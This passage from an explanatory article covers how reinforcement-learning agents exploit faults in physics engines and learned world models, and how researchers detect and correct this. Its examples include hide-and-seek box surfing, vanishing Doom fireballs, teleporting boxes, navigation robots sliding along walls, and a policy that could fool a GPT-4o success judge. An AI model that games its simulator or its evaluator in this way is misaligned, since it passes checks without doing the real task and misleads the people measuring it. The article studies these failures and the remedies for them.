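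Randomization and competition did not correct the faulty movement rule. All six strategies appeared when the researchers randomized the team sizes, boxes, walls and starting positions, but only two appeared with a fixed layout and no walls. Randomization helped the agents discover the exploit, because the movement rule was the same in every layout. The hiders responded by defending against a move that no real seeker could make, and teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock all the boxes.

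### Runaway hiders and vanishing ramps

Packt Hub, a technology news site, summarises OpenAI's list of other tricks that did not become stages of the published progression. In rare cases, hiders took a box and ran away with it endlessly. Hiders also used errors in the contact physics to remove ramps from the arena, and seekers found that running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle launched them upwards. Benson, in *Scientists have created A.I. bots that can use tools and play hide-and-seek*, adds that the hiders pushed the ramps through the outer walls at certain angles.

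| Behaviour | What made it possible | When it appeared | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seekers ride boxes | Agents can push themselves without touching the ground | About 380 million games | None; the hiders learned to lock the boxes |
| Hiders run away behind a box | Leaving the play area cost nothing | Stage not reported | A penalty of 10 points for going too far out |
| Hiders push ramps out of the arena | Errors in contact physics | Stage not reported | In a simpler version of the game, a penalty for taking objects out |
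| Seekers launch themselves off a ramp | Errors in contact physics | Stage not reported | None |

The penalties make an exploit less rewarding but don't change the physics. The penalty for leaving is ten times the reward for staying hidden, which is enough to keep hiders inside, but a ramp can still pass through a wall. Closing one loophole also leaves the others open. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, reports that the agents found further physics bugs after the developers stopped the endless running.

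In one variant of the game, the seekers had to collect food and the hiders had to protect it. The researchers hoped the hiders would build large forts around the food, but the hiders instead pushed the seekers into a corner while the seekers were still immobile and walled them in with boxes. This strategy emerged after 35 billion samples of experience when hiders lost no points for approaching the walls, about 70 billion when they lost points only after the preparation phase, and 140 billion when they lost points throughout the game. Changing the penalty therefore affected mainly how long the agents took to find the strategy. The strategy exploits the rules rather than errors in the simulated physics, since real robots could do the same to opponents that can't move.

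### When only observers can object

No one could detect these tricks from the reward alone, because it rose when they worked. Reward is an especially poor guide to the agents' behavior in a competitive game, where one team's gain is the other's loss. Baker and colleagues therefore tracked how far objects moved and how many the agents locked. Box surfing increased the movement of boxes only slightly, so someone had to watch the games to see that the seekers were riding them.

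An observer also has to decide whether a surprising behaviour is a fault. Baker told Quanta Magazine that nobody had expected box surfing but that "it was exciting when it did" happen. That reaction is reasonable in a study of whether competition produces inventive strategies, but someone hoping to transfer the strategies to robots would have to discard box surfing. A physical trial would have shown whether each behaviour worked, but neither the hide-and-seek agents nor the cheetah had a physical version.

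A simulator's apparent realism can mislead observers. Baker and colleagues call MuJoCo a high-fidelity simulator and describe the agents' behaviour as physically grounded. Quanta Magazine wrote that the simulator prevented impossibilities such as agents walking through walls, but according to Benson, the agents were pushing ramps through walls.

### Contact errors in current engines

Today's graphics-processor engines produce far more behaviour for observers to watch. *Physical AI* warns that policies can learn to exploit overlaps, false impulses from numerical jitter, and contacts that stick when they should slide. Which of these errors a learner can find depends on the time step, the collision shapes, and the tolerance and softness of the contact calculation. The warning does not describe a particular policy that has exploited these errors.

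*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, a recent audit of PhysX, the engine on which NVIDIA's Isaac simulators run, traced one such error to a fixed threshold in the collision code, although no learner had set out to exploit it. The threshold causes the code to treat the small triangles of a thin wall as having no area. In one benchmark, a robot places a can in a basket, and PhysX calculates that the can overlaps the thin basket wall by about 2 centimetres when the two are not touching. It removes the false overlap in a single time step, which throws the can out, in one case at 22 metres per second.

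The researchers replaced the threshold with the much smaller one from a later version of PhysX. On this task, the number of the benchmark's scripted demonstrations with a false ejection fell from 18 to 1. One policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes with a smaller threshold, up from 89.

A learner rewarded for throwing would have a reason to seek out this error. In a test without a robot, the researchers set the can down in 300 slightly different poses. PhysX threw it from 91% of them, a median distance of 1.55 metres, while MuJoCo with its default settings threw it from 5%. Some of the audited policies also had results on physical robots, a check that the hide-and-seek researchers lacked. Across five of these policies, the ranking in the repaired engine followed the ranking on a real robot.

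## A game player trained inside a learned simulator

A learned simulator, also called a world model, is a neural network trained on recordings of an environment to predict what follows each action. It contains no hand-written rules like the faulty threshold in PhysX, a single number that the researchers could find and change. The networks that PETS used to plan the cheetah's movements were a simple example, although PETS still carried out its plans in MuJoCo. If the predictions are good enough, a policy can train entirely inside the network.

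Wong, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators*, point out that world models learn from finite data, often for particular tasks, and generally give users less control over materials and contact than a physics engine does. World models also have no numerical time step, so engineers can't check for integration errors by replaying a run with a shorter one. Their advantage is that they can imitate anything a camera can record, including things that are hard to describe in equations.

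### Surviving in a predicted Doom level

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent inside a learned simulator of Take Cover, a level in a research version of the video game Doom. Monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs, which the agent has to dodge. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. The level counts as solved if the average score over 100 games exceeds 750.

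1. An agent that moved at random played 10,000 games, and the researchers recorded the images and actions.
2. One network learned to compress each image into 64 numbers.
3. A second network, which keeps an internal memory of earlier frames, learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die.
4. An evolutionary algorithm searched for a controller that survived as long as possible inside the second network's predictions. The controller was a simple formula with 1,088 weights, and its inputs were the 64 numbers and the second network's memory.
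5. The researchers ran the finished controller in the real game.

Doom itself did not run during the fourth step. The predicted level resembled the game in many ways. Walls blocked the agent and several fireballs could fly at once, but the number of monsters was often wrong.

In early experiments, the controller learned to move in ways that kept the monsters from firing at all during some episodes. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving a certain way. These movements do not have the same effects in Doom.

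Ha and Schmidhuber blame such failures partly on gaps in the recordings, which came from a random player that survived only 210 steps on average, or about six seconds. An imagined episode can last ten times as long. The controller also had access to the network's memory, much as if a player could read the game engine's internal data, and its moves changed that memory. The evolutionary search could therefore find moves that put the memory into a state from which no fireballs followed.

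### Making the predictions more random

The second network outputs a probability distribution made of several bell curves, and the simulator draws the next frame from it at random. One curve might represent a monster firing and another the monster not firing. A setting called the temperature, τ, controls how random the draw is. In the usual method, the program raises the probability of each curve to the power 1/τ, rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, and multiplies the variance of each curve by τ. A temperature of 1 leaves the predictions unchanged.

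If the network gives a monster a 10% chance of firing, the odds against firing are 9 to 1. At a temperature of 0.5 the odds become 81 to 1, and at 0.1 they become 9¹⁰ to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1. At a temperature of 1.3 the chance of firing rises to about 16%.

Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and ran each one 100 times in the real game. The numbers after ± show how much the scores varied.

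| Temperature | Score inside the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random player | – | 210 ± 108 |
| Best score on the public leaderboard | – | 820 ± 58 |

The two controllers that were almost perfect inside the model played the real game slightly worse than a random player. At a temperature of 0.1, the model's monsters didn't fire, whatever the agent did. Almost any controller would have earned the top score, so evolution didn't favor controllers that could dodge. The vanishing fireballs were a different failure, because the controller had to find a way to cause them. We can't tell from the table how much each fault contributed at a temperature of 0.5.

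More randomness made tricks less reliable, because a movement that suppresses a fireball in one random draw may not do so in the next. Domain randomization relies on a similar effect. With too much randomness, however, the fireballs moved erratically and the agent sometimes died for no visible reason, which made it hard to learn from experience. At a temperature of 1.30, the real score fell to 753, although the results varied less from game to game. The gap between simulated and real scores was smallest there, at 21 points, so choosing the temperature with the smallest gap would have produced a worse player than training at 1.15.

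The score inside the model fell steadily as the temperature rose, so the researchers could not use it to find the best setting and had to play the real game instead. This was easy because the real game was also a computer program, but a similar table for a robot would require hundreds of physical trials.

### Agreement, short rollouts and penalties

Better recordings reduce a model's errors, but a proof in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) suggests that they won't eliminate exploits. The paper calls a model exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

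J_real(π) > J_real(π′) and J_model(π′) > J_model(π)

In other words, π is better in reality but π′ scores higher in the model. In the earlier example, π is the sound gait and π′ is the gait that pushes a foot through the floor. If policies may change their behaviour over time without restriction, a model avoids every such reversal only if it ranks all policies exactly as reality does or gives them all the same score.

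The definition covers physics engines as well as neural networks. The paper also proves that for every reversal there is a faulty reward that would reverse the same two policies in the real environment, but no error in the physics can reproduce certain reward faults. The proof doesn't show that a reversal is large or that training will find it, and a reversal between two useless policies does no harm. Practical remedies therefore try to keep training away from harmful reversals.

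One remedy is to train several networks on the same recordings, starting from different random weights. The networks tend to agree about situations that are common in the recordings and disagree elsewhere. Training then keeps a change to the policy only if it raises the score in most of the networks. If a loophole had an independent 10% chance of appearing in each of five networks, it would appear in a majority less than 1% of the time. But the networks learn from the same data, so they share some of the same errors. If the recordings contain no falls, as in the walking study, all five may fail to predict one.

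A second remedy is to shorten the imagined episodes, or rollouts. Each prediction is the starting point for the next, so errors accumulate. If every step had a 1% chance of departing from what would really happen, a rollout of 10 steps would stay accurate 90% of the time, one of 100 steps 37%, and one of 2,100 steps almost never. Researchers therefore start rollouts from recorded real states, stop them after a few steps, and use another network to estimate the reward that would have followed. This keeps the policy close to the data, but the estimate of later reward can also be wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives a planning horizon within which a relaxed version of its safety condition is guaranteed to hold.

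A third remedy subtracts a penalty wherever the model is uncertain:

training reward = predicted reward − λ · u

Here u measures the uncertainty, for example how much several networks disagree, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose a sound gait scores 10 with no disagreement, while an exploit scores 16 with a disagreement of 4. If λ is 2, the exploit's score drops to 8, below the sound gait's. If the networks disagree by only 1, the exploit still scores 14, more than the sound gait. The penalty therefore fails when the networks all make the same mistake. A large λ also discourages good but unfamiliar behaviour.

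All three methods leave the model's errors in place. Ha and Schmidhuber also proposed removing them by running the trained controller in the real environment, adding the new recordings to the old ones, retraining both the model and the controller, and repeating. One round was enough for Take Cover, but robots have needed more.

### Robot policies trained in video models

Learned simulators have grown much larger since 2018. According to a 2026 survey also titled *World Models*, the video-generating network GameNGen simulated Doom at more than 20 frames per second, and NVIDIA trained its Cosmos models on 20 million hours of real-world video. Robotics researchers now train video-generating networks to predict what a robot's cameras will see after each action.

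Policies exploit these models. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot's policy to grasp a box by its flexible handle and lift it off a table. They trained it inside a video model that had learned from 16.5 hours of recordings of the real robot. In some simulated rollouts, the robot moved its hand into a lifting pose and the box teleported into its grasp. In others, the hand stayed at a distance and the box slid towards it. The recordings may have encouraged the first error, since a hand in a lifting pose would often have been holding a box.

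The researchers ran the exploiting policies on the real robot, recorded what happened and retrained the model on the additional data. They did this seven times, collecting 0.19 to 1 hour of recordings per round and 4.4 hours in total. The two tricks no longer worked in the retrained model. The researchers also used virtual-reality headsets to explore the model and find regions where its predictions were poor, then collected more data there.

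The final policy lifted the real box in 8 of 10 attempts, compared with 7 of 10 for a policy that imitated human demonstrations. Ten attempts are too few to show which policy is better. PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, succeeded only once after training in the same repaired model. It also learned more slowly inside the model, so its failures on the robot may not have been caused by exploits.

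The researchers also tried a smaller network as the only simulator instead of the large video model, and the resulting policies never succeeded on the real robots. Amigo and colleagues compared the spread of each model's predictions, which represents its uncertainty, with its actual error. The spread was only about 28% as large as the error for the smaller network, compared with 67% for the video model. A penalty based on the smaller network's uncertainty would therefore have greatly underestimated its errors.

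Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, studied false successes in vision-language-action models, large policies that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Their video model sometimes predicted a successful grasp when the same actions failed on the robot. They started some rollouts shortly before critical moments, especially ones where the current policy had failed, so errors had less time to accumulate. They also retrained the video model on recordings of the improved policy.

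On a Franka robot arm, the average success rate over three tasks was 51.1% after imitation learning alone, 64.5% after an earlier method of training in a video model, and 80.0% with the new method. On a second arm, the AgileX Piper, the rates were 15.5%, 18.9% and 28.9%. Each task had 30 real trials. Even the earlier method improved on imitation learning, so training in a video model can improve real performance despite the model's errors. The new method also used a more accurate video model, so the comparison doesn't show how much the shorter rollouts and retraining contributed to the gains on the robots.

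In *World-Gymnast* (2026), policies trained in a video model did significantly better than policies trained in a conventional simulator on three of four real-robot tasks. Rollouts in the video model lasted at most 40 steps, and the language model GPT-4o judged whether each had succeeded. A policy could therefore exploit the judge as well as the video model, because a video that misleads GPT-4o earns the same reward as a real success.

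Researchers are also adapting the uncertainty penalty to video. *HaWMPO* (2026) trains a separate network to estimate how unreliable each imagined rollout is and gives unreliable rollouts less influence on the policy. It outperformed earlier methods on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark. However, the network learns from hand-designed signs of error, such as inconsistent depth, and may miss others. *Towards VLA-Dreamer* (2026) proposes limiting rollout length and keeping the policy close to its pretrained behaviour.

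### Robot policies tested in video models

A video model can also score finished policies before anyone tries them on a robot. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), from Google DeepMind, compared a video model's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a robot policy. The model ranked the versions accurately on familiar tasks but predicted success rates that were too low. When the researchers changed the background or the objects for one policy, the predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship, though this was based on only a handful of conditions.

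Other video models overestimate how well a policy performs. In *DreamTrue* (2026), existing models often showed a robot completing a task after a failed grasp. The line fitted to their results implies that a policy that never succeeds would appear to succeed about 9% of the time. The paper's model reduced the average error in predicted success rates from 12.92 to 7.08 percentage points. The paper compared predictions with results from a physics simulator, so a video model would not be penalised for reproducing that simulator's errors.

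*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success for six policies, each tested in the same 90 sessions. The model received the first camera image and the policy's sequence of actions, then predicted the images that followed. The policies did not react to the predicted images, so they could not steer towards the model's errors.

Such results reveal little about a policy trained inside the model that scores it. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new states or exploits an artifact. The unrepaired model would have given a high score to the humanoid that lifted a box by teleporting it. The researchers corrected that model with data from running the policy on a real robot.

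## Navigation robots that slid along simulated walls

Researchers often compare indoor navigation methods entirely in simulation, which is useful only if the method that scores best in the simulator would also score best on a robot. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, checked this for Habitat, the simulator used in a 2019 competition, by running the same policies in a real room and in a simulated copy of it. The two sets of scores agreed poorly, largely because policies had learned to slide along simulated walls.

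### How a wall became a shortcut

In the task they studied, an agent starts in an unfamiliar building and receives camera images along with the distance and direction of a goal. At each step it can move forward 25 centimetres, turn or stop, and it succeeds if it stops within 20 centimetres of the goal. Researchers report the success rate and a measure of path efficiency, usually called SPL, for "success weighted by path length":

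path efficiency = average over episodes of S · L* / max(L, L*)

S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, L* is the length of the shortest route, and L is the distance the agent travelled. A successful agent whose route is twice as long as necessary scores 0.5.

Habitat doesn't compute contact forces on the agent. According to *Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026), it keeps a map of the floor area where the agent's cylindrical body fits. If a step would end outside this area, Habitat moves the end point back to the edge, so the agent slides along the wall. An agent that drives into a wall at an angle of 30 degrees still advances about 22 centimetres of a 25-centimetre step. The real robot in the study, a small wheeled machine called LoCoBot, has bump sensors that stop it on contact.

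Sliding also distorted the measured distance, because Habitat recorded each step as a straight line between its start and end points. An agent that slides 15 centimetres along a wall to a corner and then 10 centimetres around it has covered 25 centimetres, but the straight line cuts through the corner and measures only 18. Some recorded routes were therefore "better than optimal", shorter than the shortest route a robot could take. The formula caps each episode's score at 1, but a shortcut can still make up for distance wasted elsewhere in the episode.

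Sliding was a design choice, since it makes a simulated character easier for a person to steer. Kadian and colleagues also found it in several other navigation simulators and in video game engines. Replaying a run with a smaller time step, an easy check for numerical errors, would not have revealed the problem, because an agent slides whatever the size of the time step.

### A room and its copy

Kadian and colleagues trained nine policies by reinforcement learning, each for 500 million steps. Each policy took one of three kinds of input (colour images, depth images, or depth estimated from colour) and was trained in one of three simulators. One simulator let the robot slide along walls and move exactly as commanded. The other two prevented sliding and added random movement errors, one at half the level measured on real robots and the other at the full level.

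For the test, the researchers placed cardboard obstacles in a 6.5 by 10 metre room, in three layouts, and scanned each layout with a 3D camera to make a simulated copy. Every policy attempted five routes per layout, three times each, in both the room and the simulation. The 405 real runs took 40.5 hours with a person watching, and the 405 simulated runs took less than a minute.

To compare the scores, they defined the Sim-vs-Real Correlation Coefficient, or SRCC. If policy i scores sᵢ in simulation and rᵢ in reality, and s̄ and r̄ are the averages over all policies, then

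SRCC = Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √( Σ (sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ (rᵢ − r̄)² )

This is the ordinary Pearson correlation. It is 1 if the real scores rise in a straight line with the simulated ones and near 0 if the two have no linear relationship. The researchers also counted rank reversals, pairs of policies that come out in one order in the simulator and in the opposite order on the robot. Three of their nine policies are enough to illustrate both measures:

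| Policy | Path efficiency in simulation, sliding on | Path efficiency in simulation, sliding off | Path efficiency in the real room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth images, half movement error | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Colour images, full movement error | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Depth images, full movement error | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

With sliding on, the second policy beats the first by 0.05 in simulation but loses to it by 0.15 on the robot, and the SRCC of the three policies is 0.69. With sliding off, the three policies rank in the same order in simulation as on the robot, and the SRCC is above 0.99.

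For all nine policies under the competition's settings, the SRCC was 0.603 for path efficiency, and 9 of the 36 pairs of policies ranked in the opposite order on the robot. The SRCC for success was only 0.18, because nearly every policy succeeded almost every time in simulation, while success rates on the robot varied widely.

Kadian and colleagues then tested eleven levels of movement error in the test simulator, each with sliding on and off. The best combination, no sliding and no movement error, raised the SRCC to 0.875 for path efficiency and 0.844 for success, and reduced the number of reversals to 5. The competition's simulator had no movement error either, so the whole improvement came from turning off sliding.

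They chose this setting using the same nine policies and room on which they reported the result, so the improvement may be smaller for new policies. But there was an independent reason to expect an improvement, since the real robot stops at walls.

A high SRCC does not mean that the simulated scores are accurate. A simulator that overstated every policy's real-world score by 0.2 would still have an SRCC of 1.

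### What sliding cost on the robot

Kadian and colleagues write that policies that rely on sliding "fail disastrously" on real robots, but the failures they measured were milder. The three policies that trained with sliding averaged a path efficiency of 0.77 in the simulated room with sliding on and 0.57 with it off. On the robot they averaged 0.61, as good as the policies that trained with full movement error and better than the 0.48 of those that trained with half. Sliding inflated the policies' simulated scores but did not make them perform worse on the robot than the alternatives, at least in one small room.

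The policies trained with sliding depended on it more in larger, furnished buildings, which the researchers tested only in simulation. Turning off sliding there cut their average from 0.61 to 0.34, while the average for the policies trained with half the movement error fell from 0.59 to 0.47. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training with sliding, because the policies that trained with it also trained without movement errors.

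In the real room, the robot stopped when it touched a wall, which exposed the exploit. Its policy had finished training, so it learned nothing from the stop. To correct the exploit, the researchers had to run the trials, notice the weak correlation, trace it to sliding and change the simulator.

### A default setting that outlived the discovery

Five years later, sliding was still on by default in Habitat. Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025), in *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, examined the published code of six navigation methods. Five turned sliding off, but FGPrompt left it on, which the researchers confirmed by running the code.

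FGPrompt trains an agent to reach the place shown in a photograph, so the agent has to work out where the photograph was taken relative to its own position. The best earlier method, DEBiT, used a large network that was first trained to estimate the relative position of two views. FGPrompt used a small network that learned from the navigation reward alone, and its reported success rate was 92% against DEBiT's 94%, which made the first training stage seem unnecessary.

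Monaci and colleagues retrained both network designs under identical conditions. With sliding on, the FGPrompt design succeeded in 83.6% of episodes and DEBiT in 90.5%. With sliding off in both training and testing, DEBiT fell to 81.7% and the FGPrompt design to 31.7%, which shows that the smaller FGPrompt network's apparent success had depended mostly on sliding.

The agent trained with sliding succeeded in 54.6% of episodes when tested with sliding off, far more than the agent trained without sliding from the start. Another 100 million training steps without sliding raised this to 65.7%. Monaci and colleagues suggest that an untrained agent that cannot slide keeps getting stuck, so it seldom gets near the goal and its vision has little chance to improve. DEBiT, whose vision was already trained, gained nothing from starting with sliding. Starting in a faulty simulator can therefore help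 training, if the fault is fixed before training ends. The study didn't include a real robot, so it is unclear how much of the 65.7% success rate would transfer to one.

Sliding remains the usual practice in the neighbouring field of vision-and-language navigation, where agents follow written instructions such as "go downstairs and stop by the kitchen table". Pham and colleagues tested six of these agents on 1,839 episodes in Habitat, first with sliding and then with a rule that rejects any step into an obstacle.

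| Agent | Success with sliding | Success with blocked steps |
|---|---|---|
| OmniNav | 67.5% | 31.4% |
| ETP-R1 | 64.6% | 50.5% |
| ETPNav | 56.9% | 41.5% |
| StreamVLN | 56.0% | 27.7% |
| CMA | 30.2% | 12.1% |
| Seq2Seq | 22.1% | 10.4% |

OmniNav drops from first place to third when sliding is off. With sliding on, 38.5% to 56.8% of successes involved contact with an obstacle, depending on the agent. Most of the lost successes came from these episodes. Once steps were blocked, 44% to 91% of them became failures, compared with 11% to 42% of the successes without contact. Only three of the surveyed papers that report standard results on this benchmark state which rule they used, so readers usually can't tell how much sliding raised a published score.

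Much of the loss came from agents repeatedly pushing against the same obstacle. Pham and colleagues added a simple program that blocks a forward step if the depth camera shows an obstacle or the same step has already failed, then turns the agent towards open space. This recovered between 49% and 81% of the lost success without retraining. They have not tried it on a physical robot.

In *Revealing and Bridging the Physical Executability Gap in Vision-Language Navigation*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) instead took an existing agent and retrained the part that plans short movements, using a simulator with blocked steps and a penalty for collisions. In simulation, the share of steps with a collision fell from 34.0% to 12.7%, while the success rate stayed about the same. They then ran both versions on a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, with 60 instructions each. The original reached the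 goal without touching anything 33 times and the retrained version 41 times. The difference could be chance, but the retrained version did better in all three types of indoor space.

*A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) also identifies collisions as a dominant cause of failure on physical robots. New simulators still include sliding. *Image2Sim* (2026), which presents a simulator for training navigation agents, describes its sliding along obstacles as physically plausible. That may be true of a smooth-sided robot that brushes a wall at a shallow angle, but a robot with bump sensors like LoCoBot's would stop. Results from simulation alone don't show which case applies.

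### Scoring robot arms in simulation

Researchers who build policies for robot arms also want to know whether simulated tests can replace some real ones. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) used simulation only to test policies that had learned from recordings of real robots. The researchers replayed recorded commands and adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated arm until it followed the same path as the real one. They also placed a photograph of the real scene behind the simulated objects and copied real colours and textures onto the arm and objects.

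Li and colleagues point out two weaknesses in the correlation coefficient. It penalises a simulator that ranks every policy correctly if the relationship isn't a straight line, and it can swing widely when all the policies are about equally good. They therefore added a second measure, the Mean Maximum Rank Violation, or MMRV. For each policy, it takes the worst mistake in the simulated ranking, measured by the difference in real scores, and averages these over the N policies:

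MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ ( |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if the simulator puts i and j in the wrong order, otherwise 0 )

R is the real score. In the example with three navigation policies, sliding reverses the ranking of two policies whose real scores differ by 0.15. The MMRV is (0.15 + 0.15 + 0) / 3 = 0.10 with sliding on and 0 with it off.

For six policies on one of Google's robots, the correlation averaged 0.924 and the MMRV 0.056 over three types of task. The usual shortcut, measuring how closely a policy predicts the actions in held-out recordings, did much worse, with a correlation of 0.308 and an MMRV of 0.375. In simulation, the policy Octo-Base was very sensitive to the colours of the robot's arm, and RT-1-X was less so. Nobody had tested this on the real robot, and when the researchers wrapped its arm in gift paper, they saw the same difference.

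A simulated test has to resemble the real one to predict its results, however. Silwal, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *What Do We Learn from a Large-Scale Study of Pre-Trained Visual Representations*, compared five pre-trained vision networks in 348 experiments on three kinds of robot. Scores on a general simulated benchmark had a correlation of −0.475 with scores on four real manipulation tasks, so they were a misleading guide for choosing a network. When the researchers built simulated versions of the same four tasks, with the same number of demonstrations, the correlation rose to 0.895. Part of that correlation comes from differences between tasks rather than between networks, since reaching for a point was easy and pushing a cube was hard in both settings.

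For that comparison, they had trained one set of policies on simulated demonstrations and another on real ones, and tested each set in its own setting. They then ran the simulation-trained policies on the real robots. There, policies that had reached the target in 80% to 97% of simulated attempts never reached it, and those that had picked up a bottle in at least 70% of simulated attempts never picked one up. Although the simulator ranked networks well, arm policies trained in it transferred poorly. These policies had imitated demonstrations and had no reward to exploit, so the failures look like ordinary transfer failures.

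Navigation transferred better. One policy was trained by reinforcement learning in the Habitat simulator to find the place shown in a photograph. It succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts in a real apartment it had never seen, compared with 60% of attempts in simulation.

### High correlations and what they leave out

More recent studies report correlations that are as high or higher. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compared simulated scores with results from 752 real picking tasks and found a correlation of 0.96, with less certain results for opening and closing things. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports 0.91. Large differences in quality between policies can inflate the coefficient, though. *Tacinf* (2026) reports 0.998 for eight versions of a policy, two of which never succeeded. Without those two, the figure is 0.961.

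In *DREAM* (2026), the correlations were 0.98 and 0.99 on two tasks and the simulator made no ranking errors, but simulated success was 7 to 14 percentage points below real success in all but one case. A simulator like this can be used to compare policies, but not to decide whether a policy is good enough to use.

Accuracy also depends on the task. *X2Real* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 for general object handling, which falls to 0.74 once three precision tasks are included. When placing glasses on a wooden shelf, the policy succeeded 70% of the time in reality and never in simulation. *X2Real* still concludes that its simulator is adequate for evaluating real robots, which is hard to accept for precision work. Soft objects are difficult too. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) found that simulated scores rose and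 fell with real ones during training, though the absolute success rates sometimes differed. With only 16 to 27 attempts at each stage, chance may account for some of the difference.

Several of these tests, including those of Li and colleagues and *X2Real*, scored policies that had been trained on real recordings and so had not learned to exploit the simulator's errors. As with the video models, a high correlation for such policies gives little assurance about policies trained in the simulator, like the ones that learned to slide. Using simulated scores to choose among many versions of a policy trained on real data also reintroduces some of the simulation optimization bias.

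## Assembly robots and parts that pass through each other

Robot arm policies trained by reinforcement learning can exploit a simulator's contact errors, as the navigation policies exploited simulated walls. These errors matter most in assembly, where a robot must push a peg into a hole or mesh one gear with another. A simulated part that passes slightly through the edge of its socket can reach the goal without the alignment the real task requires.

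### Why a tight fit is hard to simulate

In *IndustReal*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a robot arm to assemble parts modelled on a standard industrial test board. The gap between each part and its socket was 0.5 to 0.6 millimetres. Their simulator advanced 120 time steps per second, the highest rate they considered practical. At that rate, a peg moving at 10 centimetres per second travels 0.8 millimetres between steps, which is more than the gap.

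Even a stationary peg can overlap its socket. Abuelsamen (2026) points out in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* that, in engines with soft contacts, the depth of the overlap is the load multiplied by a softness value that somebody chose. If the contact behaves like a spring of 10,000 newtons per metre and the arm presses down with 10 newtons, the peg sinks 1 millimetre into the rim.

Parts with complicated shapes also touch in many places at once. Tang and colleagues write that an accurate simulation may need 1,000 to 10,000 contacts for a single pair of parts. When so many contacts share a load, the equations don't determine how much each one carries. Abuelsamen cites tests in which some solvers produced false jamming forces in this situation. The engine approximates the answer in rounds and stops after a few to keep training fast, which leaves some overlap between the parts.

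Simplified shapes cause a different error. Many engines replace a part with its convex hull, the shape it would have if tightly wrapped, and the hull of a socket has no hole. *Real-IKEA* (2026) describes how coarse collision shapes seal off the space under a handle, so a simulated robot can't hook it. Tang and colleagues avoided this problem by using *Factory* (2022), a simulation framework that handles detailed geometry and had already been used to train an arm to screw a nut onto a bolt. Because learners tend to exploit simulator errors, *Factory* treats successful training on contact-rich tasks as evidence that the simulator is robust. But success alone is weak evidence, because a learner that forced the nut through the threads would also succeed.

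### Discounting episodes with overlap

Standard training taught the arm to pick up parts and carry them to their sockets, but the first policies for inserting them succeeded about 12% of the time. Tang and colleagues then added three methods, including a simulation-aware policy update that deals directly with simulator error.

1. Software takes the detailed shapes and simulated positions of the part and its socket.
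2. It picks 1,000 points on and inside the part, finds those that lie inside the solid material of the socket, and calculates how deep each one is.
3. The greatest depth, d, becomes the overlap for that episode.
4. If d is more than 1 millimetre, training ignores the episode's return. Otherwise, it multiplies the return by a weight:

weight = 1 − tanh(d / ε)

The function tanh rises smoothly from 0 towards 1, and ε sets how quickly the weight falls. If ε is 1 millimetre, an episode without overlap keeps its full return, one with an overlap of 0.25 millimetres keeps 76%, and one with 0.9 millimetres keeps 28%.

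Ignoring an episode neither encourages nor discourages the movements that led to the overlap, so a policy that forced every peg through the rim would learn nothing. The weight discourages deep overlaps by giving them less reward than shallow ones. It also reduces the reward for overlaps too small for the cut-off to catch. The one-millimetre cut-off is about twice the clearance, so without the weight a peg could pass 0.9 millimetres deep through the edge of the hole and still earn full reward.

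The designers knew before training that real solids can't overlap, and the method relies on this. They didn't have to know what the real parts would have done in an episode with overlap, only that the simulation of it was unreliable. The uncertainty penalties for learned simulators have a similar purpose, but they only estimate the error, whereas this method measures it. The correction also needs no trial on a real robot.

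### The reward and the curriculum

The second method changed the reward. A common choice is to mark a few points on the part and reward the learner for bringing them close to their goal positions. Four points along the axis of a rectangular peg don't measure its rotation about that axis, so a peg that has turned too far to fit can still score perfectly. Thirteen points spread over three axes do measure it, but they also penalise a round peg for a rotation that makes no difference.

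Tang and colleagues used a signed distance field instead. This is a function that gives the distance from any point in space to the nearest surface of an object, with opposite signs inside and outside. Before training, software computes the field of the part in its goal position. During training, it takes 1,000 points on the surface of the part where it currently is and looks up how far they lie from the surface in the goal position. In simplified form,

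reward = −log(average distance of the points)

Halving the average distance always adds about 0.69 to the reward, so going from 0.4 to 0.2 millimetres adds as much as going from 40 to 20. This keeps the reward informative during the last fraction of a millimetre. The formula doesn't take the socket into account, so a peg that arrives through the socket wall gets the same reward as one that enters by the opening, unless the overlap check discounts the episode.

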